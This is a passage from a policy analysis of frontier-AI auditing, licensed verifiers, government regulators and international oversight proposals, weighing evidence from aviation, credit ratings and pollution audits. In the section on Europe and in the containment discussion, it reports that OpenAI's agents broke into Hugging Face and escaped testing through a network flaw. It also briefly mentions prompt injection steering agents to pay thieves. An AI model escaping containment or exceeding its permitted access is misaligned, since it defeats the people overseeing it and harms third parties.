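Other work for the same client could add to the pressure. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessors who test a developer's safety conclusions with different methods, and others who supply extra staff or expertise for the developer's own testing. A firm that did both might have to judge tests it had helped design. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which consulted for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts.

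The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to new firms. These reports could reveal a shortage of verifiers, weak competition or a lack of independence early, but Congress would still have to act on them.

### What happens after a bad report

Suppose the verifier in the hacking example recommends week-long tests and tighter limits on who can use the model. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, and the government must receive the results within 30 days of the original report.

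A developer that fails to hire a verifier, refuses it access or doesn't respond to the report faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no direct penalty for a developer that responds on time and declines to make the changes. The Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. The bill's strongest power, an order from the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model, applies only when a catastrophe is present or impending.

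Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for licensed verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix gaps early. The bill seems to need this improvement most. A public finding that a company's precautions are inadequate would embarrass it and might alarm its insurers, but a company competing closely with its rivals might accept the embarrassment.

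Fathom also praises the model for making verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could lose their licences under the bill, but it protects them from nearly all lawsuits. People hurt in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one claim could bankrupt them, but with this much, a careless verifier risks little beyond its licence.

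### State laws and the bill's prospects

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 a state senator proposed SB 813, which was closer to a regulatory market. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits.

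Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, but it might never take effect because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws it would affect. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases and regulate how companies use AI.

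A single national audit would save developers from repeating much the same exercise in several states, but the timing is a problem. The July text sets no delay for the ban on state rules, but gives developers a year before their first federal audit. If Congress passed it in June 2027, Illinois couldn't enforce its requirement at the start of 2028, and federal audits might not begin until that June. Verification could start even later, because very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If nobody earned a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin.

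Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.

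By 1 December, Trahan, the leading Democratic sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Under that version, Illinois could keep a stricter audit. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

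### A standing board for audit standards

Under the bill, annual auditors are to follow "generally accepted" methods, and each verifier can propose its own. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need a permanent body to develop and update their methods. They argue that issuing fixed standards without one is harmful because inconsistent documents pile up and companies ignore them.

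They give several reasons why a fixed standard goes out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, then began to interpret and create images. Larger models can gain abilities that nobody predicted. Users also find new ways to use a model, as when programs such as AutoGPT linked many calls to a chatbot so that it could pursue multi-step plans. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if other technology improves, for example if the model can write code for a more powerful biological design tool.

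The proposed board would involve developers, auditors, governments and the public in deciding what audits should cover. Auditors would examine the whole process, from collecting data to monitoring a model after release, because tampering with training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model. They would also examine a company's safety culture, including whether managers become complacent about risk.

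Manheim and colleagues support this with examples from other industries, some of which carry over better than others.

Aviation regulators ask airline employees how seriously their company takes safety. An AI auditor could do the same next month, and might learn a good deal from engineers who think a launch date matters more than a test. But aviation regulators can also check what employees say against the record of millions of flights and the findings of crash investigations. Nuclear power is a closer match for catastrophic AI risk, because serious accidents are too rare for regulators to judge a plant by its record and they have to examine how its operator works.

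Financial auditors see a company's confidential records and publish an opinion without revealing them. This is a good model for AI auditors' access, and the FRONTIER Act resembles it. But financial auditors can check a company's figures against detailed definitions of revenue and debt, and AI auditors have no comparable definition of robustness. A permanent standards board can also be slow. The American and international accounting boards took from 2002 to 2014 to develop and issue a joint standard for recognising revenue.

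American regulators inspect drug manufacturers regularly and publish the results, while most AI audits happen when a company decides to have one. But unlike a pill's ingredients, which should stay the same from year to year, a model's behavior may change with next week's update. Manheim and colleagues also draw warnings for AI from the drug industry, where companies have captured regulators and inconsistent national rules have raised costs, especially for poorer countries.

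These comparisons support regular audits with full access more strongly than they support the claim that a board would keep up with AI. A board could still be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and someone has to supply good requirements and revise them. The board could change attack tests often while leaving the record-keeping rules unchanged for years.

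### Too few assessors and no common yardstick

Supporters of licensing disagree about whether enough people could do the work. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that technical talent isn't lacking, since capable evaluators such as METR already exist, although it admits that most frontier safety expertise is inside the developers. Speakers at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* agreed that independent assessors exist but described the field as dramatically under-resourced. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) found that work to check AI systems was still fragmented and largely ad hoc.

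Both sides could be right. A few excellent groups may be enough to show that verification is possible, but not to assess every very large developer twice a year, repeat one another's tests and follow up after incidents. Steady, compulsory demand would help by giving engineers a reason to leave developers and start verification firms. Fortune expects it to help insurers too, since they have no trusted outside assessment on which to base cover for catastrophic risks. But the first firms might have to hire most of their staff from the companies they assess.

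A shortage of verifiers could also hold back new developers. Once the system was running, a company that became a very large developer would have 90 days to hire a verifier, and its established rivals might already have booked the best ones. The harm would be smaller than this suggests, because the bill doesn't make developers wait for a favourable report before releasing a model, and a very large developer would already have over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. New verification firms might struggle more, because they would need approved methods and qualified staff before they could earn anything.

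The lack of a common way to measure safety is a more serious problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results get less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Two honest verifiers could therefore assess the same developer and reach opposite conclusions. A developer looking for an easy assessment could choose an honest verifier whose preferred tests suit its models.

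The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors, because developers currently either produce safety evaluations themselves or choose who does. If the clearinghouse also assigned assessors to developers, assessors would have less to gain from being lenient, but also less to gain from outperforming their competitors, losing some of the benefit of a market.

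### What assessment would have to cover

The Center for Democracy and Technology, the group that wanted NIST to cover whole systems, sets eight conditions for effective outside assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

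The FRONTIER Act also has a narrow scope. OpenAI supports the bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's concern that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A loan system that wrongly refused 100,000 people wouldn't meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and neither would the retailer's agent that paid out £8,400 on forged letters. A licensing law could cover such systems if legislators set a goal for each, as Hadfield and Clark suggest for hiring and banking. This would require far more verifiers, who would also have far more outcomes to learn from.

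## The case for a government regulator or an international authority

The FRONTIER Act would let the US government suspend a model only when a catastrophe is present or impending. Supporters of a government regulator think that is too late. They argue that if a failure could harm many people who never agreed to the risk, a public authority should decide how safe a model must be and be able to block its release. Others doubt that one country can do this alone, because people everywhere can use a model released in California. They want international standards, and perhaps an international body to enforce them.

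### How aviation certification works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of airliner before any American airline can fly it, and can ground the type later. Certification combines binding rules, technical standards written mostly by industry, and checks, some of which the FAA delegates.

Binding aviation rules mostly state outcomes. One requires any failure that would bring down the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour. The rule doesn't specify how to write flight software, so manufacturers use DO-178C, a standard from RTCA, a private non-profit whose committees include manufacturers and regulators. DO-178C sorts software by what would happen if it failed. The most critical software has to meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and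 to a test.

The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way to comply, but a manufacturer can use another method if it convinces the FAA that the method works. The FAA also authorises engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturer, to approve parts of a design on its behalf. It supervises them and can withdraw their authority.

A similar system for AI would use both standards committees and licensed verifiers. For example, the law might limit how often planted instructions can make an agent send money to a thief. A standards body could write the test, and the regulator could accept a better test later without changing the law. The regulator would also decide how much risk is acceptable, which most existing AI standards leave to the developer.

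But aircraft engineers have better evidence than AI developers. By the rule of three, a manufacturer that relied on testing alone would need about three billion hours (roughly 340,000 years) without a failure to show a failure rate below one per billion hours. Engineers analyse the design instead. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For software, engineers trace requirements through the code.

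Neither method works well for a large language model. Its developers train its behaviour rather than specifying it line by line, and the same trick may defeat two safeguards built on similar models. An AI regulator could have the FAA's power to refuse approval, but it would have much weaker evidence for deciding when to use that power.

### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. Anthropic had previously backed laws that required only transparency, partly because it feared that early rules would demand pointless tests and miss the real dangers. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the main evidence.

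Under a plan from Anthropic's CEO, models above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency or government-authorised private firms could do the testing. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the release. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance.

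Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. An independent evaluator would see each company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review.

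The framework would give the agency less power than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA approves it. Under the framework, a developer could release a model unless the agency found a specific violation, such as a missing report, an evaluator who had too little access, or an evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

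Anthropic also lists several optional limits on the agency, one of which would stop it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose an evaluator clears a model, and the agency's analysts then discover that the model can plan an attack on a city's water supply. The agency could restrict the model only if it found some other violation, such as a poorly qualified evaluator. That limit seems to give up a lot of safety to protect against overreach.

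Overreach is still a reasonable concern. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Washington improvised restrictions on frontier models twice in the summer of 2026, first on Anthropic's and then on OpenAI's. The Institute for Law & AI criticised one federal intervention for relying on powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process. It wants legislation to fix this. Without a proper procedure, officials may intervene anyway, and companies will find it harder to predict or challenge what they do.

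OpenAI would give the government less power than Amodei would. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the US testing centre, but lets the developer decide whether to release a model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI argues that CAISI needs expertise, computing power and credibility before it takes on larger duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that most of what OpenAI's plan needs doesn't exist yet. This is an even bigger problem for Amodei's plan, because a mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken recommendation.

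### A compulsory review by the NSA

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the access scheme in President Trump's June order to be compulsory. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, and to information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it or re-releasing it after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological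 or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The point about clearances is persuasive, since a realistic test of weapons knowledge may depend on secrets. But the review would cover only what a model could help an attacker do. It would not help a retailer find out whether a refund agent can spot a forged letter, or give an auditor better logs.

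Other proposals in Congress would also make government review compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

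| Law or proposal | Who examines the product | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification | The FAA and the engineers it authorises | Refuse approval; ground an aircraft |
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, perhaps later an agency | Seek fines, bans on further releases and limits on existing models |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | Recommend changes |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Delay release until the developer makes changes, if the NSA meets its deadline |
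| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The Commission | Fine the developer; restrict or withdraw a model already on the market |

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union shows how quickly a public office can get requirements written. The AI Act gave the Commission's AI Office the job of arranging a code of practice for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on drafts.

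Work on the code began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The code took little more than nine months, while EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act, took about three years and five months.

The code was faster largely because the experts controlled the text and didn't need national standards bodies to vote for it. Participants could comment but couldn't block a draft. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. A small group of experts can finish sooner than a committee, but it can't claim the same degree of consent.

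The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Their developers must test for risks such as loss of control, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and longer for most other kinds of harm. But each developer defines the level of risk it will accept, so the code, like formal standards, lacks a common pass mark.

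About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The initial list included no major Chinese developer.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, though this does not give them a presumption of conformity. Meta, which did not sign, has to demonstrate compliance another way.

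Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, CNA reported. That is doubtful for the incidents that caused most of the alarm, because the Act largely exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

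### The international calls of autumn 2026

A country that sets strict rules alone may drive developers and customers elsewhere, and an attack planned with a foreign model may still harm its citizens. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down unless others do too. But The Decoder reported that the signatories disagreed about what the tools should be, and that one from Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

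Three international appeals followed in the autumn.

| | September statement | October letter | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 13 October | 9 November |
| Signatories | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, and the European Commission | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Main proposal | Compulsory testing and perhaps a new international body | Containment standards and an incident registry | A common framework for evaluating models |
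| Notable absentees | The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India | Yann LeCun | The US, China, Google and Meta |

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

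Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. A UN scientific panel gave engineers more specific guidance on the same day. Drawing on aviation and nuclear safety, its members recommended several layers of protection, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. These include limiting an agent's tools, logging its activity, monitoring its behaviour and building a way to cut it off.

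The October letter is narrower than the September statement. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, and they want the registry to become public eventually. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks.

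LeCun's view is compatible with a containment standard, since such a standard is meant to prevent engineering failures. Containment is also easier to check than most properties of AI. An inspector can find out whether a test machine has a route to the internet without settling what "loss of control" means. The registry could also be useful quickly. OpenAI's agents got out partly through an unknown flaw in network software, and a prompt report would let other laboratories that use the software protect themselves.

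The Paris declaration brought in France, Japan and the UK, which had not signed the September statement. Germany and Singapore signed that statement but are not on the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold attack tests and benchmarks. A country without its own testing institute could then see how others had tested a model and compare the results.

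Developers' promises vary in strength. They agreed to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But they agreed to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a developer could arguably do without changing anything. BetaKit reported that it wasn't yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

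### China's position

For several years China has favoured international AI rules centred on the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN and opposed exclusive groups of countries. In July 2025 the government's action plan backed standards work through ISO, IEC and the ITU. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

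This is fairly close to what the September statement called for, but China didn't sign. One obstacle to wider agreement is that China also demands fairer access to technology and objects to American limits on chip exports. Several American proposals would use those limits to make other countries accept safety rules.

China's domestic standards already include pass marks. Under a 2024 document from its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, chatbot providers are to draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This test is more exact than most of the Western texts, but answers that violate "core socialist values" count as unacceptable. A government that sets the pass mark also decides what counts as a failure, and other countries are unlikely to accept China's definition.

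Technical cooperation may be easier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and many other Chinese organisations, though it doesn't represent any government's position. Much like the Paris declaration, it recommends comparable safety evaluations, ways to verify companies' commitments and joint incident reporting. It also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assesses have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

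### Slow rules, thin staff and large mistakes

Aviation standards change very slowly compared with AI. RTCA published its software standard DO-178C in 2011, 19 years after the previous version. Amodei complains in the same essay that new drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he fears that AI will overwhelm the system with new medicines. He wants faster approval for the products of AI and stricter control of AI itself. These aims are consistent, but a new AI agency could easily develop the delays he criticizes in drug regulation.

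Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he also warns that a rigid list of requirements can direct 95% of a company's compliance work to things that hardly matter. The usual remedy is to put the required outcomes in the law and let the agency change the accepted tests. Europe's code suggests that experts can write such a text in under a year, but that doesn't mean they can revise it promptly.

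Staffing may be easier to fix than it looks. Suppose five developers each submit a substantially modified model every two months, making 30 reviews a year. If each review takes the full 60 days that Gottheimer's bill allows, the NSA would need about five teams working all year. Five teams of 20 specialists would cost $100 million a year if each specialist earned the $1 million that Thomas estimates for industry salaries. That is ten times CAISI's annual appropriation, but only slightly more than Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. The NSA would probably find it harder to recruit 100 people with the right skills than to fund their salaries.

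A regulator without enough staff may be unable to use its power to refuse a release. Both Gottheimer's bill and OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but Congress could then disable the regulator by underfunding it.

A single regulator's mistake can also affect a whole country. If a licensed verifier overlooks a type of attack, a competing verifier may catch it in another developer's model, but if the only regulator overlooks it, every approved model may be vulnerable. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX with a flight-control feature that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting several groups test each model and by publishing as much of its reasoning as security allows.

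### Whether others would follow an American body

The United States and China seem unlikely to agree on an international authority soon. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A year later Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). But senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and promised further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

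The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios, and they think the country could begin without China. The version proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules. Its members would share chips, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit more countries.

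In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains why chips might give an international agency leverage over countries. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas the controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The agency could certify each country's regulation, and countries without certification couldn't import the best chips. Belfield concedes that the nuclear system took decades to build, and that the plan would be much less compelling if developers learned to train frontier models with less computing power or spread training across many sites.

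China is also developing its own chips, which weakens the threat. Export controls meant to keep China behind give it little reason to admit inspectors. And restricting market access does little to control open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Aviation offers some support for the idea that other governments will follow one country's regulator. For decades, many countries relied heavily on the FAA's judgment when they approved American aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash, however, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. European regulators also acted before the FAA, and later carried out their own review before letting the plane fly again. Other governments had followed the FAA because they trusted its work, and they stopped when they lost that trust.

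An American AI body would have to earn that trust in a less stable political setting. According to CNA, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories until 11 October 2026 from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests. A government that had just lost such access would have good reason not to depend on an American certificate.

Countries could instead agree on test methods and share results while each kept the power to refuse a model. This doesn't require a treaty or a single leader, and the Paris signatories have promised some of it. It would make national regulators better informed, but it wouldn't stop a developer in a country without rules from publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

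## Whether standard-setters and auditors paid by industry can be independent

Under most of these proposals, developers would pay for much of the work. They would fund a self-regulator, as brokers fund FINRA, or hire licensed verifiers. Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor.

An examiner may go easy on a paying client. Other industries have had this problem for decades, and their experience suggests that industry money does less damage than letting each company choose and drop its own examiner. Good evidence supports this for auditors, but there is much less evidence about standard-setters.

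### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

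Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
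- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
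|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as legal | about 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants the researchers had assigned to them. The new system therefore changed how the same firms reported and didn't just attract more honest auditors. It seems that a verifier of AI systems could hire conscientious people and still produce lenient reports if its clients could replace it.

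Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the drop, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom took severe action over small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report, did most of the cleaning up. Honest reports on AI developers may likewise change little unless someone acts on them.

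The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The money in the pool came from the study's funds. A compulsory levy on the plants would probably have worked much the same way, since no plant could have withheld its share to punish an auditor, but the trial didn't test one.

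### Back-checks on AI auditors

A government could copy most of this for AI, though it would have far fewer reports to check. Suppose a verifier has four clients, reports on each twice a year and softens every report. If another team repeats a random 20% of its assessments, the verifier has about a 17% chance (0.8^8) of going a year without a check. Repeating half of them would cut that to 0.4%. AI verifiers would therefore need a much larger share of their reports checked than Gujarat's auditors did.

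Measurement is a harder problem. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. But two honest teams can reach different conclusions about how well an AI agent resists attack. If the government fined verifiers for disagreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to run only the tests everyone else runs. It would be safer to check whether verifiers ran the tests they described, and to pay them a bonus for finding serious faults that the second team can reproduce.

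Randomly assigned assessors would also need longer terms, because they may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields like this. A three-year term that the developer couldn't end early would give the assessor time to learn the systems without having to please the client.

### Credit ratings

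A bank that sells bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them, even though investors rely on the rating. If the agency gives a poor rating, the bank can hire a different agency for its next bond. This "issuer-pays" model lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis, when highly rated mortgage investments collapsed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest payment by issuers affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored complex debt products after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that handled the business of rating them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia found that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business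 at stake. Both results are consistent with the findings from Gujarat, but neither study randomised anything, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain some of the gap.

The reforms that followed were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to payment up front, so that they would earn a fee even if the issuer disliked the result. Congress later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The FRONTIER Act's ban on paying annual auditors according to their findings is a similar reform. It removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

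### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is a better guide to what may happen when an industry writes its own rules. The US chemical industry's trade association launched the programme in 1989, five years after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members had to adopt codes with more than 100 management practices. They had to keep reducing their pollution, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

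King and Lenox used the emissions figures that factories had to report to the government, weighted by toxicity. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members polluted more than non-members when the programme started, even allowing for the size and type of factory, and afterwards improved more slowly relative to similar factories. In one analysis, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by about 2.

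King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The difference also wasn't statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time, although that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left in those years. King and Lenox are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement.

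Two later papers by the same pair of researchers found mixed effects. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of companies that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership reduced accidents. Their main method gave a fall of about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%, while another method gave a fall of only 0.66.

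Perhaps members worked harder to prevent accidents than pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, an AI industry code might work well at stopping thieves from stealing a developer's models but poorly at protecting loan applicants from a faulty system.

The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. This helps members, but it may also weaken the pressure on them to improve.

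In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Gujarat's ordinary system also had outside auditors, so outside auditing seems to be a weak remedy by itself. This is a problem for the White House accord, which requires outside auditors but leaves out nearly everything that made them honest in Gujarat.

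### The nuclear industry's institute

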